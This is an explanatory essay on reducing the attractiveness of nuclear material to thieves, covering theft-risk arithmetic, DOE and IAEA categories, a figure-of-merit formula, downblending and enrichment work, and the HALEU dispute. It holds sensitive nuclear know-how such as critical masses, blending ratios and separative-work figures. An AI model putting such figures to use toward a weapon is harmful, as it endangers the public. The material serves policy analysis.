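# Making Nuclear Material Less Attractive to Thieves, and Whether the Idea Carries Over to AI Model Weights

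## What makes nuclear material worth stealing

Nuclear security aims to keep the uranium and plutonium that could go into a nuclear explosive away from people who might build one. Most of it consists of guards, fences, vaults, alarms and careful bookkeeping. A second approach is to change the material itself by diluting it, replacing it with something weaker, or binding it up with other substances, so that a thief would gain little by stealing it. Specialists call this reducing the material's *attractiveness*, which means how useful it is, in the form in which a thief would take it, to someone who wants a nuclear explosive. Governments have applied the idea to uranium and plutonium for decades. Companies that hold AI model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model run, also worry about theft, but it is much less settled whether anyone can make weights less useful to a thief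 in a comparable way.

### Materials and units

Uranium from the ground is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ slightly in mass. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily when a neutron strikes it and releases more neutrons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them takes a specialised plant that exploits the small difference in mass, and few countries own one. Regulators classify enriched uranium as highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and otherwise as low-enriched uranium (LEU), which includes the fuel of ordinary power stations.

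Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 captures a neutron. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemical processing can separate them without an enrichment plant. A thief could therefore use chemistry alone to recover plutonium that had been mixed with other elements to make it less useful, but would need enrichment to undo a mixture of uranium isotopes.

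A chain reaction sustains itself only when enough material is in one place. The smallest amount that can sustain one is the critical mass, and the *bare* critical mass is that amount for a sphere with nothing around it. The bare critical mass of uranium rises steeply as enrichment falls, which is the main reason LEU is of so little use in a weapon.

Spent fuel is fuel that has been used in a reactor. It is mostly uranium, with roughly one percent plutonium and a few percent fission products, the fragments of split atoms. The fission products make it intensely radioactive when it leaves the reactor, but this radioactivity declines over the following decades.

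The rad and the gray both measure the radiation energy that a kilogram of tissue absorbs; one gray is 100 rad. The rem adjusts that figure for how much biological harm a given kind of radiation does. For gamma rays, the main danger to someone standing near spent fuel, a rem and a rad are about the same. A dose rate, in rad or rem per hour, is how fast exposure builds up, and the total dose is that rate multiplied by the time spent exposed. The National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, a 2000 report by a panel of American scientists on surplus weapons plutonium, gives a dose rate of about 20 rem per hour at the surface of bare plutonium of the kind found in spent fuel. It also gives about 500 rem as the short-term total dose that carries an even chance of death within 30 days. At that rate, a person would need about 25 hours in contact with the metal to reach that dose.

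### The arithmetic of theft

The case for changing the material rests on a simple product:

expected gain = chance of getting the material × chance of turning it into a weapon × value of the result

Guards affect the first factor, and changes to the material mainly affect the second. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, estimated a similar chain of factors for the risk to society, with the damage an attack would do as the last term. He considered four ways for a terrorist group to acquire a bomb or its ingredients: outside attack, insider theft, purchase on the black market and a gift from a state. His guesses, weighted by how often groups would try each, imply a 20 percent chance that an attempt at acquisition succeeds. He then assumed a 40 percent chance of producing a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplied together,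 these give a 5.6 percent chance of a nuclear attack per attempt. With two groups, each 30 percent likely to make an attempt in a given year, the chance of an attack over a decade is about 29 percent.

Bunn thought the inputs were too uncertain for anyone to calculate the risk reliably, and noted that informed estimates of the risk over a decade ranged from 1 to 50 percent. The structure of the calculation is more useful than its numbers. Because the factors multiply, halving either the chance of acquisition or the chance of a working bomb cuts the result from 5.6 percent to 2.8 percent. Bunn estimated the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss from one successful theft is $1.12 trillion. A change to the material that halved the thief's odds of a working bomb would cut that loss by $560 billion, even after the guards had failed.

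That last point is probably the best argument for the second approach. The owner knows where the material is before a theft, but afterwards, as Bunn put it, "it could be anywhere", and searching for it or trying to catch it at a border is a poor substitute for preventing the theft. Diluted material is still harder to use in a weapon after it has been stolen, when the vault no longer protects it.

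The thief and the bomb-maker may also be different people. By the time Bunn wrote, the International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded eighteen seizures of stolen HEU or separated plutonium that the states concerned had confirmed. Many thieves apparently meant to sell such material, but none of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer. A thief who plans to sell the material cares about its price, which should depend on what a buyer could do with it. Making the material less attractive ought to lower that price, provided that buyers can tell what they are being offered.

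One complication is that thieves choose their targets. Bunn argued that the sites with the weakest security dominate the risk, and that a site with material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than a site with material for ten. Diluting nine-tenths of a large stock may therefore achieve very little, since a thief needs only a small part of what remains. The benefit comes when a site has no weapons-usable material left, or at least less than a thief would need.

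The two factors are also not fully separate. Dilution makes material bulkier, so a thief has more to carry for the same amount of plutonium or uranium-235. The National Academies panel considered low concentration a serious obstacle to the theft itself, because concentration determines how many people and how much equipment and time the thieves need.

### What guards do

Guards have two broad strategies. They can keep intruders from reaching the material (denial of access), or they can stop intruders who reach it from completing their task (denial of task). A thief's task is to carry the material out. In a 1997 draft, *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security*, the US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants, called these strategies "denial" and "containment" when applied to theft. Recapture and pursuit were the fallbacks if both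 failed.

The strategy a site needs depends partly on what it holds. If intruders could assemble a crude nuclear device on the spot, stopping them at the exit is too late, so the guards have to keep them out. The 1997 draft prescribed this strategy, called denial, for that case, and containment for smaller quantities, which become dangerous when a thief collects enough of them. DOE's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) defined a timely response by comparing the time adversaries need for their task with the time responders need to act. In August 2026, the department replaced that order with DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), under which each site works out its own protection strategy.

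All this is a large expense every year. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, two branches of the department expected to spend nearly $900 million on physical security in fiscal 2004. Heightened alert after the attacks of September 11, 2001 was costing individual sites an unplanned $18,000 to $200,000 a week, mostly for overtime, and the guards were tired. In 2003 and again in 2004, the department enlarged the attacking force it planned against. GAO also warned in 2004 that sites where intruders might improvise a nuclear device might need stronger protection strategies, at very high cost.

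Changing the material can avoid some of these problems. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) describes a plan to blend down weapons-usable material at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which would have removed most of the security concerns about it. A guard force has to be able to match an unknown number of attackers. The amount of processing that stolen material needs does not depend on how many attackers there are, although the thieves' ability to do that processing depends on who they are.

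### Three kinds of adversary

The National Academies panel distinguished three threats involving plutonium, and the same division is useful for uranium. In the first, which the panel called "host-nation breakout", the state that owns the plutonium takes it back for its own arsenal, so there is no theft. In the other two, somebody steals it, either for another state or for a group smaller than a state.

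| | Recovery by the owner state | Theft for another state | Theft for a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of plutonium | Several hundred to thousands of kilograms | Tens to perhaps 200 kilograms | As little as one bomb's worth |
| Access to the material | No physical limits | Thieves have limited time and equipment | Thieves have limited time and equipment |
| Technical skill | High | Moderately high in the receiving state | Probably lower than the receiving state's |
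| Weapon performance wanted | High | Moderate | Low |
| Concern about detection | Negligible if done openly, substantial if done in secret | High until the material reaches the state, moderate to high after | High throughout |

The panel gave the three equal weight, on the ground that the most worrying one changes with time and circumstances.

Some invented numbers show why one change to a material can affect them so differently. Suppose the change adds five processing steps before anyone can use the material. An owner state, with its own plants and trained staff, completes each step 99 times in 100. A state that receives stolen material succeeds 90 times in 100, and a small group working in hiding succeeds 50 times. The chance of completing all five steps is then 95 percent for the owner, 59 percent for the receiving state and 3 percent for the small group. If the group started with Bunn's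 odds, 20 percent for acquisition and 40 percent for a working bomb, its combined chance falls from 8 percent to 0.25 percent. The owner state can repeat any step that goes wrong, so the added steps only delay it. The panel thought discovery during processing would almost certainly end a small group's project, so the group may not get a second try.

Consistent with this, the panel rated the difficulty of dissolving the material and separating out the plutonium as a barrier of low importance against the state that owns the material, but of high importance against a small group.

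The 3 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If the group's success rate per step rises to 80 percent, its chance of finishing rises to about 33 percent. Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. If instead half of all groups include somebody who can do the whole job, and the other half have nobody who can do even the first step, a group's chance of finishing is 50 percent, however many steps the owner adds. The protection therefore depends a good deal on how scarce the skills are, and on whether a group can recruit people who have them or pass the material to someone who does.

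Groups able to make a bomb from material that is already usable are not necessarily very scarce. Bunn quotes a 1977 US government study which concluded that a few people with a modest machine shop and no access to secret literature could possibly make a crude bomb if they had the material. Russia Matters' *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, from 2011, likewise describes it as plausible that a technically sophisticated group could make, deliver and detonate one. The chance that thieves could turn weapons-usable material into a bomb is therefore large enough that changing the material could reduce it.

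Small groups also need less from a weapon than states do. Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles* that even a poor device with any nuclear yield would in most cases far exceed a conventional explosion, which would meet such a group's requirements. A state is more likely to want efficient weapons with a higher yield. Changing the material so that it makes a worse bomb may therefore deter a state but not a terrorist group. To work against the group, a change has to prevent a nuclear yield altogether or require work the group cannot do.

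Bathke and colleagues, from three US national laboratories, also complain that people confuse the risk from the state that holds the material with the risk of theft. They use "proliferation resistance" only for what impedes that state, and "physical protection" only for what impedes thieves and saboteurs. A fuel can rate well on one and poorly on the other.

### Sabotage and dirty bombs

Attractiveness concerns only nuclear explosives. The 2004 and 2005 GAO reports list other risks from the same material, including sabotage that disperses radioactivity and "dirty bombs", which use conventional explosives to scatter radioactive material. Neither needs a chain reaction, so enrichment and critical mass are irrelevant to both. A saboteur does not even have to leave the site afterwards. In terms of the product above, someone who reaches the material can use it without a difficult conversion, so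 there is no second factor for dilution to reduce.

Material that is well suited to a bomb can be poorly suited to spreading contamination, and vice versa. Fresh HEU is only weakly radioactive, which makes it attractive to a bomb-maker but a poor source of contamination. Spent fuel is closer to the reverse. The DOE order of 2026 puts highly irradiated material in its lowest class of attractiveness, alongside LEU. That ranking is sensible for bomb ingredients but would be badly wrong for the harm an attacker could do by blowing a hole in a storage building, so the order also requires sites to protect radiological material according to the consequences of its loss or sabotage. Mixing plutonium with radioactive waste makes it harder to turn into a weapon but leaves more radioactivity for a saboteur to scatter, so the risk of sabotage alone is reason to guard the finished product.

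## Rating how attractive a material is

Regulators use tables to rate how attractive nuclear material is to thieves, based on its form and quantity. These ratings help determine how heavily a site guards its material. Scientists at three US national laboratories have also devised a formula that calculates a single score from a few physical properties of a metal. The formula is better suited than the tables to comparing unfamiliar mixtures, including ones that exist only in plans.

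### The American table

Under the 2026 DOE order, a US site first gives its material an attractiveness level, from A for assembled weapons to E for material of very little use in a weapon. The level and the quantity together then determine the material's category, from Category I, which requires the strictest protection, to Category IV, which requires the lightest.

| Level | Examples | Category I | Category II | Category III |
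|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons and test devices | Any amount | – | – |
| B | Weapon parts, ingots, metal ready for recasting | 2 kg / 5 kg | 0.4 kg / 1 kg | 0.2 kg / 0.4 kg |
| C | Oxides and other compounds, fuel assemblies, alloys, concentrated solutions | 6 kg / 20 kg | 2 kg / 6 kg | 0.4 kg / 2 kg |
| D | Weak solutions, residues that need extensive processing | – | 16 kg / 50 kg | 3 kg / 8 kg |
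| E | Highly irradiated material, very weak solutions, all uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | – | – | – |

In each pair, the first figure is for plutonium and the second is for uranium-235, not counting any other uranium mixed with it. Each figure is the minimum amount for its category. Anything below the Category III figure is in Category IV, as is everything at level E.

The levels mostly reflect how much work it would take to turn a stolen item into usable metal. Wilkey and Crawford, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and DOE, explain in *Graded Safeguards* that level B metal needs only recasting, level C material needs simple chemical processing, and level D material needs a good deal more. The levels also reflect whether the item is so radioactive or heavy that a thief would struggle to handle it. The paper describes an earlier version of the order, but its five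 levels were much the same.

They also admitted that the numerical limits between levels were "somewhat arbitrary", and described cases in which reviewers had overruled those limits. The standard criteria put uranium fuel embedded in graphite at level C, but two laboratory studies moved it to level D, because a thief would have to carry a large quantity of it and the graphite added a processing step. Another study moved pieces of plutonium metal weighing less than 5 grams from level B to level C, because combining them into one large piece takes extra work.

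Such decisions can save a site a lot of money, because level D has no Category I and its threshold for Category II is about eight times level C's. Stronger containers or constant monitoring may justify relaxing some other protective measure, but Wilkey and Crawford were clear that these measures do not change the attractiveness level, because the level describes the material itself.

Sites often hold several forms of the same material, and a thief might take more than one. To add them up, a site converts level C material into an equivalent amount of level B by dividing the mass of plutonium by three and of uranium-235 by four. Suppose a building holds 1.5 kilograms of plutonium as metal (level B) and 3 kilograms of plutonium in oxide (level C). Each lot alone is Category II, but together they count as 1.5 + 3/3 = 2.5 kilograms of metal, which is Category I.

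This procedure comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023). The 2026 order replaced it but kept the same thresholds and divisors. A contractor remains bound by the old requirements until its contract is changed. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, replaced the old order with the new one in its contract on August 18, 2026.

### The international table

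Most other countries take their categories from INFCIRC/225, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) recommendations on physical protection. Revision 5, from 2011, is still current. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear activities, includes its table in US export and import rules as *Appendix M to Part 110*.

The IAEA table has no attractiveness levels. Plutonium is in Category I from 2 kilograms, and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is in Category I from 5 kilograms of uranium-235. DOE uses the same two thresholds for pure metal, but the IAEA applies them to every chemical form. The IAEA table also covers LEU, placing uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent in Category II from 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and uranium below 10 percent in Category III from the same amount.

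The same 5 kilograms of uranium-235 can therefore end up in very different places:

| Form of the material | DOE category | IAEA category |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, 93 percent enriched | I | I |
| Oxide, 93 percent enriched | III | I |
| Uranium hexafluoride, 30 percent enriched | IV | I |
| Any form, 19 percent enriched | IV | III |

DOE's version allows finer distinctions and saves money where material is hard to use. But an owner who turns HEU metal into oxide can hold four times as much before reaching Category I, even though Wilkey and Crawford describe the processing a thief would need to reverse the change as simple. The IAEA table sets the same threshold for both forms.

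Both tables make some allowance for radiation. The IAEA counts material as unirradiated if it gives off no more than 100 rad per hour at one metre, a threshold that specialists dispute. The IAEA also excludes plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope that produces a lot of heat.

The categories are unlikely to change soon. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), its plan for Revision 6, sets a target of mid-2029 for publication and limits the revision to topics such as computer security, insiders and unclear definitions, which do not include the categories. Revision 5 also has no explicit guidance on minimising HEU, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. A state can therefore follow the recommendations closely without asking whether its material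 could be made less attractive.

### A formula for attractiveness

The tables are less helpful with new kinds of fuel recycling. Conventional reprocessing separates spent fuel chemically and yields pure plutonium. Several proposed schemes would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium, neptunium or other elements, and their supporters hoped that such mixtures would be useless to a thief. DOE asked the laboratories to find out. Bathke and colleagues rated the products with a figure of merit (FOM), which comes in two versions. The one they recommend for judging theft is:

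FOM1 = 1 − log10[ M/800 + Mh/4500 + (M/50)(D/500)^(1/log10 2) ]

Here M is the bare critical mass of the metal in kilograms, and h is the heat it gives off in watts per kilogram. D is the dose rate, in rad per hour, one metre from the surface of a piece with a mass of M/5. A higher score means a more attractive material.

The three terms in the brackets are penalties for size, heat and radiation. Each reaches 1 when the material matches an accepted standard for being impractical to use.

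The standard for size is uranium enriched to 20 percent, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium. Its bare critical mass is roughly 800 kilograms, which is where the 800 comes from.

The reference material for heat is plutonium that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, the kind used in the generators that power some spacecraft. It gives off about 450 watts per kilogram and has a bare critical mass of about 10 kilograms, so one critical mass produces about 4,500 watts, roughly the power of two electric kettles.

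The radiation standard is 500 rad per hour at one metre, which Bathke and colleagues treat as enough to protect the material from handling. They added the factor M/50 because a metal with a large critical mass requires more handling, which increases exposure. The exponent, about 3.32, makes the score fall by 1 when the dose rate doubles from 500 to 1,000 rad per hour, since 2 raised to that power is 10.

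Uranium is the easiest case because its heat and radiation are negligible, so only the first term matters. At 20 percent enrichment, the bare critical mass is about 800 kilograms, so the term is 800/800, or 1. Its logarithm is 0, and the score is 1. At 93 percent, the bare critical mass is about 53 kilograms, so the term is 53/800, or 0.066. Its logarithm is −1.18, and the score is about 2.2. Each tenfold decrease in critical mass raises the score by 1.

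Weapons-grade plutonium scores higher. King, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *The application of a figure of merit for nuclear explosive utility*, give its bare critical mass as 10.7 kilograms. The critical mass alone would produce a score of 2.9, and the other penalties, mainly heat, lower it to about 2.6.

Radiation barely lowers the score until it is intense. A metal with a critical mass of 50 kilograms and no significant heat scores 2.20 without radiation and 2.17 at the IAEA's threshold of 100 rad per hour. Its score falls to 0.97 at 500 rad per hour and about 0 at 1,000.

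Bathke and colleagues divide the scores into four bands:

- Above 2, the material is "preferred" for weapons and its attractiveness is high, roughly DOE's level B.
- From 1 to 2, it is attractive, though less so, and comparable to level C.
- From 0 to 1, it is unattractive, comparable to level D.
- Below 0, its attractiveness is very low, comparable to level E.

The line at 1 matters most because they consider an effective weapon possible in principle with any material above it. The lines at 0 and 2 are a factor of ten to either side. For a metal with negligible heat and radiation, a score of 2 means a bare critical mass of 80 kilograms, and a score of 0 means 8,000 kilograms.

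Bathke and colleagues chose the constant so that LEU would score 1 at its upper limit of 20 percent, which means the score is not independent support for that limit. The formula extends an existing judgment about uranium to materials that had no agreed limit. Weapons experts at Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed the formula and agreed that it captures the main factors as well as an unclassified formula can. Their agreement is reassuring, but outsiders can't check the classified knowledge behind it.

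The formula's scores also match DOE's levels only loosely. Uranium enriched to 19 percent scores just under 1, which corresponds to level D, but DOE puts it at level E whatever the quantity. The formula rates metals by their physical properties, while DOE's levels also depend on chemical form.

### Plutonium from power stations

Reactor-grade plutonium, which comes from the spent fuel of power stations, has less plutonium-239 than weapons-grade plutonium and more of the isotopes that give off heat and stray neutrons. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more plutonium-238 builds up and the lower the plutonium scores. But Bathke and colleagues found that the score never drops below 1. It is in the high band for fuel that spent a short time in the reactor and in the middle band for fuel that spent a long time there, so a small group could still find the plutonium useful.

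They also scored the mixtures from the new recycling schemes. Leaving neptunium with the plutonium did not change the score. Also leaving in americium and curium lowered it, mainly because curium is hot, but the product was still attractive. The product also becomes more attractive in storage, because the most important curium isotope has a half-life of only 18 years.

Adding lanthanides, a group of metals among the fission products, worked better. About a fifth of the lanthanides in the original spent fuel was enough to bring one such mixture into the low band. But the operator has to remove them before making new fuel, so the material loses this protection while still inside the plant.

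Leaving uranium mixed with the plutonium can make the material less attractive, but it takes a lot of uranium. For plutonium from typical spent fuel that had cooled for ten years, the mixture had to be at least about 80 percent uranium to rate low in attractiveness. If the plutonium was left with its neptunium, americium and curium, about 75 percent was enough.

They found no "silver bullet". No fuel cycle they examined justified relaxing either international inspections or protection against theft. The 2012 journal version, published in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Technology*, has the same conclusion.

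There are reasons to be this strict even though some of the mixtures scored below 1. A plant with an unattractive final product can still handle something more attractive partway through, as happened in one electrochemical process in the study. A thief can also try to purify what he steals, and the scores for diluted mixtures don't take this into account.

A lower score still has some value above the line. *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material* (Bathke, Sleaford and colleagues, 2010) recommends encouraging a process whose product scores 1.1 over one whose product scores 2.5, while protecting both.

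### Why some readers dismissed reactor-grade plutonium

The second version of the formula, FOM2, gives very different results. Some plutonium isotopes, especially plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a simple weapon, those neutrons can set off the chain reaction too early, which reduces the yield. FOM2 therefore adds a fourth penalty, MS/6,800,000, where S is the number of these neutrons that each kilogram of metal releases per second.

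This constant is based on reactor-grade plutonium, which contains at least 20 percent plutonium-240. Plutonium with exactly 20 percent gets a penalty of 1 from its neutrons alone. The other penalties can only add to that, so its score must be below 1. This makes reactor-grade plutonium unattractive under FOM2 more or less by construction.

The neutron penalty is reasonable for the adversary Bathke and colleagues had in mind, a state with limited skills that insists on a reliably high yield. They thought very few states fit this description. A more advanced state can build a weapon that is less sensitive to the neutrons, and a small group would accept the lower yield. Bathke and colleagues suspect that applying the penalty to every kind of weapon led people to believe that nobody could use reactor-grade plutonium.

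The penalty has no effect on HEU, which emits few neutrons, so anyone who used FOM2 to plan protection against theft would rank HEU correctly but underrate plutonium. Some proposals would make plutonium less attractive by adding plutonium-238. About 8 percent is enough to reach the low band under FOM2, but FOM1 requires 80 percent, and Bathke and colleagues knew of no lasting source for that much.

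### Dilution that a thief can undo

Two diluted materials can have the same score but differ greatly in how hard they are to restore. Mixing 1 kilogram of plutonium with 4 kilograms of uranium produces a material that is 80 percent uranium and scores about 1. Mixing 1 kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium with 3.8 kilograms of natural uranium produces 20 percent enriched uranium, which also scores about 1. Either way, the thief has to carry about five times the weight.

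A thief can recover the plutonium with chemistry alone, but would need an enrichment plant to recover the 93 percent uranium. Mixing a material with another isotope of the same element is *isotopic dilution*, while mixing it with different elements is *chemical dilution*. Bathke and colleagues note that, given time and some technical ability, purification can make any of their diluted materials attractive again, except uranium-233 or uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238.

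Plutonium has no good equivalent of uranium-238. Almost any mixture of its isotopes can be made to explode, so adding one isotope to another does little. Plutonium-238 is the exception because of its heat, but nobody has a large enough supply of it. Owners of surplus plutonium are therefore mostly limited to chemical dilution.

DOE's levels partly reflect this difference. Uranium diluted below 20 percent drops straight to level E. Under the order that Wilkey and Crawford described, solids containing plutonium had to be diluted much further, to below 0.1 percent plutonium by weight, to reach level E. Between 0.1 and 10 percent, they were at level D. A mixture of 20 percent plutonium and 80 percent uranium would have been at level C, although the formula places it at the edge of the low band. DOE's caution makes sense if thieves might purify the mixture.

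Whether the adversary can purify the material also determines what to put into the formula. Bathke and colleagues proposed in 2010 that analysts should score the purified element when the adversary is a state, and the unpurified metal when it is a thief. For the spent thorium fuel of a proposed Indian reactor, they calculated a score of minus infinity for the unpurified metal, because it has no critical mass, but found that most of the plutonium and uranium-233 in the same fuel was highly attractive once separated.

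King and colleagues also studied theft, but they scored the plutonium as if the thief had already extracted it, and counted the difficulty of extraction separately. This seems safer, because a score for unpurified material depends on a guess about the thief's abilities, and a reader who sees only the score has no reason to suspect that.

### What the score leaves out

FOM1 has no term for time, skill or money. It describes a piece of metal, but a thief has to do most of the work before that metal exists. King and colleagues list the other factors that matter: how hard the material is to handle during the theft and to move afterwards, how hard it is to convert into metal, and how much of it is available to steal.

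Their example was a design for a reactor called LIFE, which would use laser-driven fusion to burn up surplus weapons plutonium. The fuel came as pebbles 2 centimetres across, each with about half a gram of plutonium. Even before irradiation, a thief would need some 15,000 pebbles to collect 8 kilograms, the amount that King and colleagues use as their unit of weapons-grade plutonium. After almost six years in the reactor, the plutonium still scored above 1, so by the formula it was usable, but the thief would have to steal and process about 20 tonnes of pebbles to get the equivalent of those 8 kilograms.

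They compared this with mixed-oxide fuel, an ordinary reactor fuel that contains plutonium. One fresh assembly weighs about 660 kilograms and holds three to four times their unit. Its plutonium still scored above 2 after four years in a reactor. The two fuels' scores differ by only about one band, which gives little idea of how much harder the pebbles would be to exploit.

King and colleagues suggested correcting for quantity by multiplying the score by a number between 0 and 1. This number would be close to 0 if the site held much less than one unit of plutonium and close to 1 if it held much more. The correction works for their reactor, where the scores are always positive, but fails for very unattractive material, which has negative scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.1 gives −0.2, so the material appears more attractive when there is less of it.

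They had no comparable method for rating the difficulty of processing, and in 2009 they knew of no published one. One reason is probably that the difficulty of a chemical process, unlike critical mass or heat, depends on who is attempting it, so it cannot be expressed as a single number for the material.

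## Blending down highly enriched uranium

*Downblending* is isotopic dilution on an industrial scale. A plant mixes HEU with uranium of much lower enrichment, the *blendstock*, until the product is LEU. A thief cannot undo this dilution with chemistry. The product is also reactor fuel, so the owner can sell it and recover some of the cost of enriching the uranium. Since the 1990s, Russia and the United States have together blended down more than 650 tonnes of HEU.

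### From stockpile to fuel

A government first has to declare that it no longer needs the material for weapons, and then decide what to do with it. In 1996, DOE chose to blend down about 200 tonnes of surplus HEU and sell as much of the LEU as it could, up to 85 percent, as reactor fuel, according to the *Amended Record of Decision* (2011), a notice from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of DOE that looks after the weapons stockpile.

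The plant then converts the surplus HEU, which may arrive as metal, oxide, scrap or solution, into a form that mixes evenly. Reactor fuel has to be uniform, and stirring two powders together would leave separate grains of HEU in the product. Plants therefore usually mix the uranium as a liquid or as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed.

The blendstock can be natural uranium, slightly enriched uranium, or depleted uranium, which is what remains after enrichment and has even less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The amount needed follows from the fact that mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. Suppose 1 kilogram of HEU with enrichment h goes into B kilograms of blendstock with enrichment b, and the product has enrichment p. Then:

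h + bB = p(1 + B), which gives B = (h − p) / (p − b)

Blending 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent down to 19.75 percent with natural uranium (0.711 percent) takes (93 − 19.75) / (19.75 − 0.711), or about 3.8 kilograms of blendstock, and yields a little under 5 kilograms of product. Blending the same kilogram down to 4.5 percent with 1.5 percent blendstock takes (93 − 4.5) / (4.5 − 1.5), or 29.5 kilograms, and yields 30.5 kilograms.

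Using blendstock that has already been enriched helps limit a third isotope, uranium-234, in the fuel, although natural uranium would do the second job with only 23.4 kilograms. Natural uranium contains only about 0.005 percent uranium-234, but weapons-grade uranium contains roughly 1 percent, because uranium-234 is lighter than uranium-235 and enrichment concentrates it even more strongly. Fuel specifications limit uranium-234 because it is far more radioactive than the other two isotopes, which increases the radiation doses of workers who make fuel, and because it absorbs neutrons in the reactor.

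One kilogram of HEU contains about 10 grams of uranium-234. That is 0.041 percent of the 24.4 kilograms of product that natural blendstock would give, and 0.033 percent of 30.5 kilograms. Russia lowered the concentration slightly further by making its blendstock from depleted uranium, from which earlier enrichment had already removed most of the uranium-234. However, producing the blendstock requires additional enrichment work.

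Once the streams have mixed, the plant samples the product to check its enrichment and purity. A fuel factory then turns it into pellets and rods, and after a few years in a reactor it becomes ordinary spent fuel.

### How far to blend

An owner can stop blending just under the 20 percent limit for LEU or continue to the 3 to 5 percent that ordinary power stations use. How much the choice matters depends on whether the adversary has an enrichment plant.

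If he has one, the relevant quantity is separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, which companies sell in separative work units (SWU). The textbook calculation uses a "value function" of the uranium-235 fraction x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

A plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste. The work it does is:

SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

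A plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste needs about 225.5 kilograms of feed to make 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent, and it discards the other 224.5 kilograms. The product and waste terms are about 2 and 1,296, and subtracting the feed term of about 1,098 gives 200 SWU.

The plant could also do the job in two stages. It would first make 4.7 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, which takes 180 SWU, and then enrich that to 93 percent, which takes only another 20. Reaching 20 percent therefore takes about nine tenths of the work needed to make weapons-grade material.

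| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 93 percent | Work already done | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 225.5 kg | 0 | 200 SWU |
| 4.5 percent | 22.1 kg | 138 SWU (69 percent) | 62 SWU |
| 10 percent | 9.6 kg | 165 SWU (83 percent) | 35 SWU |
| 20 percent | 4.7 kg | 180 SWU (90 percent) | 20 SWU |

Counting atoms makes this less surprising. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 20 percent has four. By then the plant has removed most of the uranium-238 and has much less material left to process.

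A state with an enrichment plant would have to do about three times as much work to recover its HEU from 4.5 percent uranium as from 20 percent. Even that much work is not much of an obstacle to a state with a big plant. American power reactors alone use about 15 million SWU a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), enough to recover some 240 tonnes of HEU from 4.5 percent fuel. For such a state, downblending mainly delays re-enrichment and makes a decision to re-enrich easier to notice.

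A small group has no enrichment plant, so none of these figures applies to it. The question is whether it could use the material without enriching it further. Nobody thinks it could with uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, but specialists disagree about 19.75 percent.

### The dispute over the 20 percent line

LEU with between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235 is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Research reactors have used it for decades, and many designers of new power reactors want to use it too. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), who included the hydrogen bomb designer Richard Garwin, argued in *Science* that the 20 percent limit is too high for the amounts these power reactors would use.

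Part of their case is the history of the 20 percent limit. In 1954, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied uranium of various enrichments for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme. The commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent could not be used in weapons in any amount, but that uranium between 10 and 20 percent could be, given enough of it. It allowed exports of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent, but only in small quantities. Later American security rules kept the 20 percent limit and dropped the condition on quantity.

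The reasons for this are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that HALEU was rare at the time, that a research reactor held too little of it for a weapon, and that regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors were implausible. Officials also expected plutonium-fuelled reactors to become widespread, and HALEU would have seemed a minor worry by comparison.

The proposed power reactors hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that TerraPower's Natrium reactor would use fuel enriched to an average of 18.5 percent and Oklo's Aurora would use fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. Kemp and colleagues estimated that a practical weapon is possible above about 12 percent, and that a single reactor might contain enough material for one. They asked for a new study by the weapons laboratories,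 with independent review, and proposed either limiting power reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent or guarding large amounts of anything above that as Category I. Category I security aims to prevent theft, while HALEU now reaches Category II at most, where the aim is to detect theft early.

The first objection is that the estimate may be wrong. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubted that the simple formula behind it works for uranium this dilute. They also thought Kemp and colleagues had selectively quoted one of their main sources, J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Mark told Congress in 1984 that one could imagine such a weapon on paper at 10 percent enrichment, but he added that the penalties were "quite tremendous".

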